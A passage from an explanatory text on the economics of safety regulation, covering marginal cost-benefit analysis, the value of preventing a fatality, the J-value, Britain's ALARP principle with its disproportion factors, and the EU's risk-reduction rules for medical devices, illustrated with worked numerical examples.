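The £62 million is an average. Compared with the slabs, the thicker pipe costs another £15,625 a year and averts another 0.0000316 casualties, or about £494 million per extra casualty averted. UKOPA already rejects the thicker pipe using the average, so this comparison doesn't change its decision, but it would if the average fell just under the limit.

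The cap from the last section is a quicker way to apply the plain rule. At UKOPA's value of £2.5 million per death prevented, removing all the risk from this pipeline would be worth about £1,080 a year, so neither option could be worth its cost. UKOPA still treats the slabs as a borderline case because British law requires a duty-holder to spend more than the benefit is worth, up to a multiple that UKOPA sets at ten.

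A poor measure can also pass a cost-benefit test if it is bundled with a good one. A contractor who offered A and C as a single package for £130,000 could show that it removes 95% of the risk, a reduction worth £760,000. The operator would do better to buy A and then assess C separately.

Assessing every measure separately, however, causes the opposite mistake when measures depend on each other. Take the earlier site, where sensors notice 10% of intrusions and guards stop 10% of those. Suppose intrusions would cost £1 million if none were stopped, and raising either figure to 90% costs £200,000. Either improvement alone prevents another 8% of the loss, worth £80,000, so each fails the cost-benefit test. Making both improvements costs £400,000 and prevents 80% more of the loss than the original site does, worth £800,000.

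An analyst could avoid all of these mistakes by computing the total bill for every combination of measures and choosing the smallest. That is easy with four measures, which have 16 combinations, but 20 measures have more than a million. A practical substitute is to test promising packages as a whole and then check the effect of removing each part in turn. The sensors are worth keeping in the package because removing them would save £200,000 but lose £720,000 of protection. Removing C from the contractor's package is worthwhile, since it would save £80,000 and lose only £40,000 of protection.

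### At most 37% of the expected loss?

A well-known result in computer security puts an upper limit on the whole budget. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Spending z lowers the probability of a breach from v, its value with no spending, and the firm stops when the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two families of curves,

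v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1),

where α and β describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best budget never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss without protection, or about 37%.

The second family is the exponential curve from above in a different notation, which makes it easy to see where the 37% comes from. Write u for k·V·R₀, the initial harm divided by 1/k. The best spending as a share of the initial harm is then

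x*/(V·R₀) = ln(u)/u.

This fraction is zero at u = 1, rises to a maximum of 1/e (about 37%) at u = e ≈ 2.72, then falls. Little is worth spending on a small risk, and when the risk is very large compared with 1/k, spending removes it so efficiently that a small share of the initial harm is enough. At the example site, u is 16 and the best spending is 17% of the initial harm. The 37% is a ceiling, and most cases fall below it, although people sometimes quote it as a recommended budget.

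Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In their second family, spending barely reduces the risk when a breach is nearly certain, so a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information.

The ceiling depends on the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held more generally, and Jan Willemson (2006) showed that it did not by constructing a curve that met their basic conditions but justified spending up to 50%. Yuliy Baryshnikov (2012) later showed that the limit is 37% whenever no extra dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

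That condition often fails for physical safety measures. If the only measure available at the example site cost £400,000 and removed the whole £800,000 expected loss, it would be worth buying at 50% of that loss. Sensors and guards that work only in combination also violate the condition. The model also assumes that the firm cares only about its average loss and counts only its own losses, so it excludes harm to customers.

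### Where the price of a death comes from

Everything so far depends on V. When the harm is death, British analysts use the value of preventing a fatality. This name is more accurate than "the value of a life" because the figure is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose that 100,000 people each face an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay £20 to remove it. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, without knowing whose it would be.

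*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, describes the figure this way. It also warns that the value is not meant for emergencies or rescues, so it does not apply to a decision about whether to dig out a trapped miner.

According to *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain*, the transport ministry has based its figure on willingness to pay since 1993. The largest part is the "human cost", which covers grief, suffering and the lost enjoyment of life. It rests on a 1997 study in which researchers asked people what they would pay for small reductions in risk. In 2012 prices, the human cost of a road death was £1,117,101. Lost economic output added £585,716 and medical costs £1,006, for a total of about £1.7 million.

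Current figures are higher, mostly because the ministry raises the old estimates in line with national income per head. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for a road death in Great Britain, in 2023 prices despite the title. For deaths at work, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost. UKOPA's £2.5 million is the £1 million that HSE used in 2001, adjusted for inflation.

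Three official or semi-official figures fall within about 10% of one another, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because they aren't independent. HSE's 2001 figure came from the value used for roads. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, from the British transport research laboratory TRL, points out that the willingness-to-pay method has not changed since 1997, nor the method for lost output since 1993.

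How much this matters depends on the decision. *The Green Book 2026* recommends finding the "switching value", the value at which an uncertain figure would reverse the decision. At the example site, B is worth its cost if preventing a death is valued at more than £1.5 million, and C only if it is valued at more than £8 million. Anywhere between those values, the analysis supports B but not C, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the right figure is £2 million or £5 million.

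Discounting can matter just as much. HSE advises analysts to discount future costs by 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits by about 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. Over 40 years at 1.5%, B's benefit falls from £40,000 to about its £30,000 price. With HSE's current figure in place of £2 million, the discounted benefit is about £34,000 and B passes again. A and C are far from break-even in either case.

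### Should anyone put a price on a death?

Many people find it repugnant to put a money value on life. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life and health are not commodities, and that turning them into dollars hides moral choices behind a technical calculation. The usual reply is that a price is unavoidable. An operator who turns down measure C has declined to spend £8 million per expected death averted, even if nobody calculates that figure. *The Green Book 2026* adds that leaving a value for safety out of an appraisal would in effect treat it as worth nothing.

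This reply is right about consistency, but the fact that every decision implies a price doesn't mean a survey can find the correct one. Black and Niehaus accepted the implied price but rejected attempts to derive a "value of human life", which they considered irrelevant to safety decisions and likely to turn the public against safety standards. They wanted to use the cost per life saved only to compare spending in different fields. Spending then centred on about $300,000 per life saved, and a much higher figure meant that the money could prevent more deaths elsewhere.

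That avoids the survey but relies on existing practice instead. If every industry spends too little, comparing industries will not reveal it.

*The Green Book 2026* warns that survey answers about willingness to pay are often biased or inconsistent, and says that good evidence of what people actually do is preferable. Few people have practice in thinking about a risk of 1 in 100,000. Philip Thomas and Geoff Vaughan (2015) argued that the results of the study behind the British figure, which relied on the answers of 167 people, were not a valid basis for it. Members of the original research team published a reply defending the study.

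One objection to cost-benefit analysis is that it can be unfair in who pays and who benefits. Poor people can afford to pay less for safety, so a value based on each person's willingness to pay would give them less protection. British practice avoids this by using one average for everybody. But a single total still treats a tiny risk to a million people the same as a large risk to ten workers if the expected number of deaths is equal. The price put on risk was also meant only for small risks. Someone who would accept £20 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept £1 million for a 1 in 2 chance, although the price per unit of risk is the same. The total also doesn't reflect whether the people at risk agreed to it.

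Under HSE guidance, a cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument for a decision, and it can't justify doing less than established good practice requires.

### The J-value

Thomas had already helped to develop an alternative that doesn't ask people what they would pay. Thomas, Stupples and Alghaffar (2006) introduced the J-value (J for "judgement"), which builds on an earlier measure called the life-quality index. The index assumes that a person's quality of life depends on income G and remaining life expectancy X, in the form

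Q = G^q · X.

The exponent q measures how much income matters compared with length of life. Advocates estimate it from how people divide their time between work and leisure, since people who work longer give up free time for money.

A safety measure lengthens life expectancy slightly but costs money. It is worth having as long as Q doesn't fall. For small changes, Q stays the same when the proportional loss of income, multiplied by q, equals the proportional gain in life:

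q · ΔG/G = ΔX/X.

Summed over the remaining years of everyone affected, without discounting, this allows spending of up to G/q for each year of life gained. The J-value is the actual cost divided by this maximum. A measure is worth its cost if J is below 1, but not if J is above 1.

Suppose that average income is £40,000 and q is 0.1. The limit is then £400,000 per year of life. If the people at the example site would otherwise live another 40 years on average, measure C saves 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years, and the most anyone should pay for it is £160,000. C costs £80,000, so its J-value is 0.5 and it passes. It failed by a factor of four when preventing a death was valued at £2 million.

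The result is very sensitive to q. If q were 0.2 instead, C would have a J-value of exactly 1. The J-value replaces uncertain survey answers with an uncertain exponent inferred from working hours, which are hardly a more obvious guide to attitudes to death. Most people can't freely choose their hours, for example. The J-value also leaves out fear, pain and everything else that people value besides money and time.

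Counting years of life instead of deaths gives a measure more credit for saving a 20-year-old than a 75-year-old, which some people find sensible and others unjust. The choice between the two matters most where harm comes late in life, as with cancers caused by low doses of radiation. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) applied the J-value to the evacuations after the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. They concluded that permanent relocation had not been worth its cost for most of the people moved after Chernobyl, or for any of those moved after Fukushima.

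### The price that society actually pays

If everyone followed the marginal rule with the same V, the last measure adopted in each field would cost about the same per life saved. When these costs differ, moving money from the expensive field to the cheap one would save more lives for the same total spending.

Actual spending is far from this. In the examples that Black and Niehaus collected, the cost per life saved ranges from $0.2 million to $500 million, with the highest figure for treating iodine at nuclear plants. Removing half the sulphur from a power station's smoke cost $0.2 million per life saved with a 30-metre chimney, but $2.5 million with a 120-metre one.

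In the best-known survey of this kind, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues gathered published economic analyses of 587 American measures, adjusted them where they could to make them comparable, and calculated the net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

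| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, $1 million buys about 53 years of life through medicine and about four months through controls on toxic substances. In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham (1996) estimated that reallocating the money spent on 185 measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year in the United States, roughly doubling the number saved.

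Ackerman and Heinzerling objected that many of the most expensive rules in the data had never come into force, so there was no spending on them to redirect. Regulators may even have rejected some of these rules because of their high cost per life-year, which would be evidence that they were applying something like the marginal rule. Controls on toxic substances can also prevent illness and protect wildlife, benefits that are left out of a ratio based only on years of life.

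The medians are also averages, and like averages at a single site, they don't show what the next measure would cost. The cheapest ways to save years of life in medicine may already be in use, and the next $1 million might buy far fewer than 53 years. A fair comparison would need the cost of the next measure in each field, which a list of past analyses can't supply. Still, the medians for medicine and toxic substances differ by a factor of almost 150, and only very large corrections would close that gap.

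## How does the ALARP principle decide that a risk is low enough?

British safety law is stricter than plain cost-benefit analysis. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if it can show that the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The test comes from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road collapsed, and the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been "reasonably practicable" to make the road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". In the passage that HSE quotes, he says the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less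 weight cost should have.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same idea to work in general. Employers must protect their employees, and other people affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say ALARP instead. HSE applies the same tests to both phrases, but lawyers in court must use the one in the legislation.

### Who has to prove it

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an accused duty-holder must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, whereas in most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of its case. One reason is that the duty-holder chose to run the activity. Another is that it already knows the plant, the alternatives it considered and what they would have cost, while an inspector or an injured worker would have to find these out.

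The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a measure costs £80,000 and estimates of its benefit range from £5,000 to £80,000, so that the cost is between 1 and 16 times the benefit. The operator has to prove gross disproportion, so this uncertainty is a reason to install the measure. It would instead favour the operator if an inspector had to prove that the measure was worthwhile.

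HSE therefore tells its staff to presume that the duty-holder will adopt the measure unless the duty-holder can rule it out, rather than to balance costs against benefits. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most real cases fall in between, and the courts have given little guidance on them.

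### Three regions of risk

HSE also looks at how large the risk is. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear plants. HSE did so in 1988 and later extended the framework to other industries. It divides risks into three regions, and for the risk of death HSE suggests these boundaries:

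| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE would rule out an activity in the top region whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the middle region, people tolerate a risk because they want the benefits and expect someone to control the risk properly. Risks in the bottom region are comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life.

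These figures are for one person, usually a hypothetical one with the greatest exposure, whereas expected deaths are for everyone at the site. Suppose the same ten people at the example site are always within range of the accident. Without any measures, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, which equals the limit for workers and is ten times the limit for neighbours. Measure A reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000, and B to 1 in 20,000. Even with all four measures, it is 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the lower boundary.

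Risks in most industries are far below the upper limits, so the limits rarely determine whether a risk is low enough. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

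HSE describes all of these numbers as guidelines to apply with common sense. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

### The duty continues below the lower boundary

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, says in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* that the legal duty is separate from the three regions and that duty-holders must meet it however small the risk is. They therefore cannot treat the table's 1 in a million as a fixed target and stop there.

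ONR has its own upper benchmark, the Basic Safety Level, and lower benchmark, the Basic Safety Objective, for each of nine numerical targets. Once a risk is down to the lower benchmark, ONR will not usually look for further improvements, so that its inspectors can spend their time on more serious risks. The operator's duty does not change. If the risk at a site were 1 in 2 million and a £200 sign would remove £400 of expected harm, an inspector would be unlikely to ask about the sign, but the operator should still put it up.

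The upper benchmark doesn't determine whether an operator has met its legal duty either. ONR points out that a risk can be unacceptable even though the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. The operator would then have met the ALARP duty, but ONR could still expect it to stop operating.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, came close to treating the lower boundary as a stopping rule. For sites covered by the regulations on major accident hazards, it assumed that nothing beyond good practice was reasonably practicable in the lowest region, although operators should at least consider obvious and cheap measures. That assumption may be a fair guess about what a full comparison would show, but it can be wrong, as with the sign.

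### Starting from good practice

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. The duty-holder begins with established good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a particular kind of case. If a standard specifies the guard for a machine, the employer fits that guard. The people who agreed the standard have already considered the risk and the cost, so employers don't have to repeat the work.

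ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, followed by guidance from regulators, standards from other bodies, and finally unwritten but well-established practice in an industry. HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice, and doesn't expect every company to copy a few that choose to do more. But it warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough.

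An employer can use a method other than good practice if it controls the risk at least as well. Good practice is therefore the minimum, and the cost comparison applies only to further measures.

This saves much effort, but it depends on the standard being up to date and suitable for the site. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which explains how its Hazardous Installations Directorate judges major hazards, notes that most guidance for onshore industries doesn't deal adequately with risks to the public. An operator whose guidance has this gap, or who uses a new technology, has to do more than follow the standard.

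### What more could be done?

Next, the operator lists further measures. ONR reduces the rest of the demonstration to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't they do it? The list should include partial measures and combinations, since an operator who can't afford to rebuild an old plant to modern standards may still be able to upgrade part of it.

Some kinds of safety measure are preferable to others even when they reduce the risk equally. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) ranks removing or reducing the hazard first, followed by preventing accidents, detecting and controlling them, protecting people from their effects, and finally evacuation and rescue. An operator who could store a smaller amount of flammable liquid should consider that before buying more fire hoses.

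Fitting a device throughout a system may cost far too much, but HSE expects duty-holders to check whether it would be reasonable to fit it only in the parts where the risk is highest or installation is cheapest.

When several options pass the test, HSE expects the operator to choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if a less protective one is much cheaper. HSE also says to compare each option with the present situation, which can let a poor measure pass as part of a good package. Taken literally, this instruction would require measure D at the bare example site, where the four measures together pass easily, but not at a site that already has the other three.

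Oil & Gas UK recognises that an expensive option may be reasonably practicable on its own, but not after the operator has installed a cheaper one. In such cases, it suggests also considering how certain each option's effect is and how high the option ranks in the order of preference.

### Counting the benefit

The benefit of a measure is all the harm it would prevent, including deaths, injuries and illness. It can also include avoiding evacuations and cleanup after an accident. In HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, preventing a death from cancer counts twice as much as preventing a death from another cause. If a measure against explosions also reduces exposure to fumes, both effects count.

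Some measures move a risk from one group to another. In HSE's example, a ventilation system protects workers by blowing fumes out of the building, where they may harm the public. The analyst subtracts that harm from the benefit to workers. HSE treats measures that create a new hazard differently. For example, scaffolders may put up screens, called fans, to protect passers-by from falling objects, but the scaffolders could fall while doing so. The employer must also make that work as safe as reasonably practicable, and should leave out the fans if they would still create more risk than they prevent.

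### Counting the sacrifice

The sacrifice includes the cost of buying, installing, operating and maintaining the measure, of training people to use it, and of any production lost because of it. HSE allows only necessary costs and excludes "gold plating", so a duty-holder can't make a measure look unreasonable by pricing a more expensive version than is needed.

Lost production is the easiest cost to exaggerate. If installing a safety measure stops production on an oil platform for two weeks, the oil is still in the ground and the company can sell it later. The company loses mainly the interest on the delayed income, plus some extra operating costs. If a factory can install the measure during a maintenance shutdown already planned for next spring, it shouldn't count the cost of a special shutdown.

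HSE does not consider whether the duty-holder can afford the measure, because it wants to hold struggling and rich companies to the same standard. The plant's age does matter, because fitting equipment to an old plant can cost more than designing it into a new one, and the old plant has fewer years left to benefit from it. Two similar plants of different ages can therefore both satisfy ALARP even though one is more dangerous.

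### How much disproportion is gross?

The last step is to divide the cost by the benefit. The duty-holder can refuse the measure only if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of 1. The ALARP factor is higher, but HSE has no algorithm for calculating it and says staff must judge each case on its merits. No court has set a number either.

Rules of thumb that go back to evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry suggest a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For members of the public, they suggest about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high. ONR attributes these rules to John Locke, a former head of HSE.

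HSE's other figures don't quite match these. For major hazards, HSE tells inspectors to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, near the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable region. Those figures aren't limited to the public, so a worker at high risk could have a factor of 10 under one rule and 3 under the other. The HSE checklist also describes a factor above 10 as unlikely, though 10 is the minimum at the upper boundary in the guidance for inspectors.

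Cost-benefit analysis already justifies more spending at a more dangerous site, even if the disproportion factor stays the same, and Tucker's remark in *Edwards* could mean no more than that. HSE goes further by raising the factor with the risk, which gives extra weight to each death prevented where the risk is high, though it acknowledges that no authoritative case law considers whether the factor should rise.

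One argument for requiring a larger margin when the risk is high is that the value of preventing a fatality was meant only for small risks. HSE adds that errors in the analysis do more damage at high risk. The argument against is that the same money might prevent more deaths if spent on many people who each face a small risk.

### A chemical plant that might explode

The HSE checklist includes a worked example of how much a company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Its estimated probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years.

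For each kind of harm, the analyst multiplies the number of people by the value of preventing one case, the yearly probability and the number of years. The values are from 2003.

| Harm | People | Value per case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
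| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

HSE then applies a factor of 10 because the consequences of the explosion would be severe. That gives about £93,000, and a company using a smaller factor would have to justify it.

The limit may seem small for an accident that would kill 20 people and cause about £37 million of harm at these values, but the chance of the explosion happening in 25 years is only 1 in 4,000. The limit therefore depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would be about £930,000. HSE tells inspectors that estimates of how often such accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

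A measure that removed only half the risk could justify half of the £93,000.

### What the factor changes at the example site

At the example site, whether the operator must buy measure C depends on the factor chosen. The table shows the measures in order, again with a prevented death valued at £2 million.

| Measure | Cost | Value of harm removed | Cost / benefit | Factor of 2 or 3 | Factor of 10 |
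|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50,000 | £720,000 | 0.07 | Adopt | Adopt |
| B | £30,000 | £40,000 | 0.75 | Adopt | Adopt |
| C | £80,000 | £20,000 | 4 | Refuse | Adopt |
| D | £100,000 | £4,000 | 25 | Refuse | Refuse |

With a factor of 2 or 3, the operator stops after B, as under plain cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 10, it stops after C. The operator doesn't add D at any of these factors, because D would cost 12.5 times its benefit even if the operator skipped C and left more risk for D to reduce.

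The answer can therefore depend on who is at risk. If the ten people are workers, the Sizewell rule of thumb gives a factor of at most 3, so the operator can refuse C. If they are neighbours, their risk after A and B is 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the limit for the public and suggests a factor close to 10. At that factor, the operator must buy C.

After A and B, the workers' risk is well inside the tolerable region, where HSE's guidance on major hazards leaves the factor to professional judgement. If an engineer takes a factor of 1 at the lower boundary and 10 at the upper one, and draws a straight line between them, the factor at this site is about 1.4 and C fails. If the engineer draws the line on a logarithmic scale of risk instead, the factor is about 6.1 and C passes. Both methods are reasonable, and HSE hasn't chosen between them.

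Uncertainty also weakens the case for refusing D. HSE says that some inputs to these analyses can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. D's ratio of 25 is only 2.5 times the disproportion factor of 10, so the result isn't compelling if the operator used middle estimates. Before relying on the calculation, the operator would need to show that its estimates were already cautious, or reduce the uncertainty.

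### The factor on a smooth curve

The exponential model from the previous section shows how much extra safety a given factor buys. With a disproportion factor F, the operator continues until the next pound removes less than 1/F of a pound's worth of harm. The best amount to spend becomes

x = ln(F·k·V·R₀)/k,

and the harm that remains is worth 1/(F·k). At the example site, where the initial harm V·R₀ is £800,000 and 1/k is £50,000, this gives:

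| Factor | Spending | Value of remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £139,000 | £50,000 | £189,000 |
| 2 | £173,000 | £25,000 | £198,000 |
| 3 | £194,000 | £17,000 | £210,000 |
| 10 | £254,000 | £5,000 | £259,000 |

A factor of 10 raises spending by about 83%, not tenfold, and cuts the remaining harm by 90%. The extra £115,000 removes £45,000 of harm, so the total cost of spending and remaining harm is about £70,000 higher than under plain cost-benefit analysis.

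Whether that £70,000 is wasted depends on how accurate the estimates are. F and R₀ appear in the formula only as a product, so a factor of 10 leads to the same spending as a factor of 1 at a site with ten times the initial risk. If the analyst has underestimated the accident's probability tenfold, an operator using a factor of 10 will spend what plain cost-benefit analysis would have recommended with the correct probability. If the estimate was correct, the operator has paid for a margin it didn't need.

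### Train protection after Clapham

A well-known British decision of this kind followed a train collision near Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people in December 1988. The inquiry recommended fitting the rail network with automatic train protection, which monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if it is going too fast to stop at a red signal. The system would prevent many accidents, though it would not have prevented the one at Clapham, where faulty wiring had made a signal show the wrong colour.

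In the 1990s the railway industry concluded that fitting the system everywhere would cost several times the value of the lives it would save, and the government accepted this. The railways instead installed the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System, which regulations made in 1999 required. It applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal or approaches certain signals too fast, but doesn't monitor the train's speed continuously.

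When the cost is several times the benefit, the decision depends on the factor chosen. The industry could refuse the full system with a factor of 2 or 3, but might have had to install it with a factor of 10. The cheaper system also made the full one harder to justify, because the full system would then prevent only the accidents that the cheaper one missed.

In October 1999, before the cheaper system was in general use, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another, killing 31 people. Automatic train protection would have prevented the accident. This doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because accepting some risk means expecting some deaths. Judging the decision requires knowing whether the estimated number of such accidents was reasonable and whether the factor was high enough.

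### Removing protection that already exists

Operators can also try to use the test to remove safety measures. Suppose measure B at the example site breaks down two years before the site is due to close. A replacement costs £30,000 but would remove only £2,000 of harm in those two years. The cost is 15 times the benefit, so even with a factor of 10 the operator could argue for leaving B broken.

This argument is called reverse ALARP, and Oil & Gas UK rejects it. The operator must still meet good practice, and Oil & Gas UK reasons that repairing the measure must be good practice because someone installed it. The operator can leave the measure out if the original reason for it has gone, for example because the site no longer stores the dangerous substance.

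HSE's principles lead to much the same result, because HSE treats good practice as a minimum. It also expects inspectors to accept weaker controls only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance proves far less toxic than people thought or many fewer people are at risk.

Oil & Gas UK's reasoning goes a little too far, because a company may have installed something beyond good practice, and HSE allows such a company to go back to the accepted standard. There is also an economic objection, since spending the £30,000 reduces the risk by the same small amount whether B has just broken or was never there. An operator who could refuse to install B now should therefore be able to refuse to repair it.

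The main argument for treating the two cases differently is about incentives. If operators could let protection lapse as a site approached closure, safety would decline just as the equipment was getting old. Closing dates also change, so an operator could refuse a repair because the site had two years left, extend the site's life by two years, and then refuse again for the same reason.

ONR may accept a facility's short remaining life as a reason not to add a new safety measure, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away.

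## When do a saturation rule and ALARP give different answers?

Under ALARP, a British operator can refuse a safety measure because it costs far too much for the harm it prevents. For much of the 2010s, the European Commission held that medical device makers could not refuse a measure for that reason, a reading of the law that came close to a pure saturation rule.

### Stopping only when nothing more helps

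European directives from the 1990s required makers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". Makers usually showed that they had done so by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks. An annex to its 2007 edition described ALARP, and in November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to Europe's use of the standard. In response, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a new European edition, *Medical devices* (2012), which kept the standard's text but added annexes listing seven points where it departed, or might seem to depart, from the law.

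Under these annexes, a manufacturer had to reduce even negligible risks and could not stop at a chosen level of acceptable risk. It also could not use ALARP to take cost into account, because the directives required risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations". The standard listed three kinds of control in order of preference: safe design, protective measures, and information for users. A manufacturer had to use all three, except any that would "not improve the safety".

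This excludes both a fixed target and a comparison with cost, leaving only saturation, in a form so strict that any improvement counts. The annex applied this exception to whole kinds of control, but people using the rule soon applied the exception to single measures as well.

Under a saturation rule, a maker may never be able to stop adding controls. Bills (2020), in *ISO TR 24971:2020*, objected that a maker can always add one more control and gain some improvement, "even if it is infinitesimal". Bills, who had served on the ISO committee responsible for the standard for more than 20 years, also thought it difficult, if not impossible, to prove to an auditor that a risk was as low as possible.

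The rule has one natural limit, because a measure that adds as much risk as it removes doesn't improve safety. But measures may become far too expensive long before they reach that limit.

### The notified bodies' end-points

Before most medical devices can go on sale in Europe, an independent certifier called a notified body has to check them. A working group of notified bodies and industry representatives tried to make the rule usable in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that a strict reading left makers not knowing "where to stop in reducing risk" and might keep safe, affordable devices from patients.

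They also cited a recital in the 1993 directive (one of the introductory clauses that explain a law's purpose), which calls for "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. This is a good argument against a complete ban on considering economics, although the recital still puts protection first.

The group proposed that a maker should treat a risk as acceptable if death or a serious decline in health is unlikely. Otherwise, the maker has to reduce the risk until it reaches an end-point. The paper gives four examples:

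1. The device meets the harmonised European standards for its type.
2. If there are no such standards, it meets other recognised standards or publications.
3. If there are none of those either, it meets criteria that the maker has set from historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art.
4. Further measures do not improve safety.

Only the last of these is a saturation rule. Meeting a standard is much like following good practice under ALARP. The opening question, whether serious harm is unlikely, works as a fixed target of the kind the annexes had excluded. The group did insist that makers must not trade safety against business interests and must document the end-point they used.

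According to a note on the cover, the Commission had not accepted the paper, so it was only guidance. The working group wasn't neutral, because 12 of its 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations.

In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) quote consultants' advice that makers who want to consider the economic side "should create a separate document for that purpose". They regard this as concealment, and argue that an unworkable rule encourages makers to fudge their reasons for stopping. The advice may have a more innocent explanation, because ISO 14971 doesn't cover business risk. But if a maker stopped adding safety measures because of cost, an inspector who read only the safety file wouldn't find that reason there.

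### What the law requires now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) replaced the main directive on medical devices. It still requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but defines this as reduction "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino take an example from ISO's guidance. The maker of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to operate on tissue, could make it safer by lowering the power until it no longer worked. Under the regulation's definition, the maker doesn't have to do this.

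The definition concerns medical benefit, and the regulation's general requirements don't mention cost. A 2021 amendment to the European edition of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) confirms that a maker's criteria for acceptable risk must comply with the regulation. For other markets, ISO 14971 lists ALARP as one of the approaches a maker can choose, so a company could stop adding safety measures to the same pump at different points in different markets.

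BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), in which a notified body answers manufacturers' questions, gives the plainest version of the current European rule. Manufacturers should keep adding controls until "no further risk reduction is achieved" or until more controls would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. BSI adds that economic practicability does not justify accepting unnecessary risk.

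Cost can still indirectly affect what makers must do. The regulation requires them to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which ISO defines as generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, assessors now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a maker has reduced risks as far as possible. A component that almost no hospital can afford is unlikely to become general practice, so makers will seldom have to fit it. BSI acknowledges that cost may influence the evidence used to establish the state of the art.

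Cost can also affect safety directly, because patients may not get a device that is too expensive. Suppose 10,000 patients a year receive an implant, and an extra seal would cost £200 per implant and prevent 0.02 deaths a year. That is £2 million a year, or £100 million per death prevented. If the higher price means that 1% of these patients go without the implant, and each of those 100 patients has an extra 1 in 100 chance of dying as a result, the seal causes one death a year, 50 times as many as it prevents.

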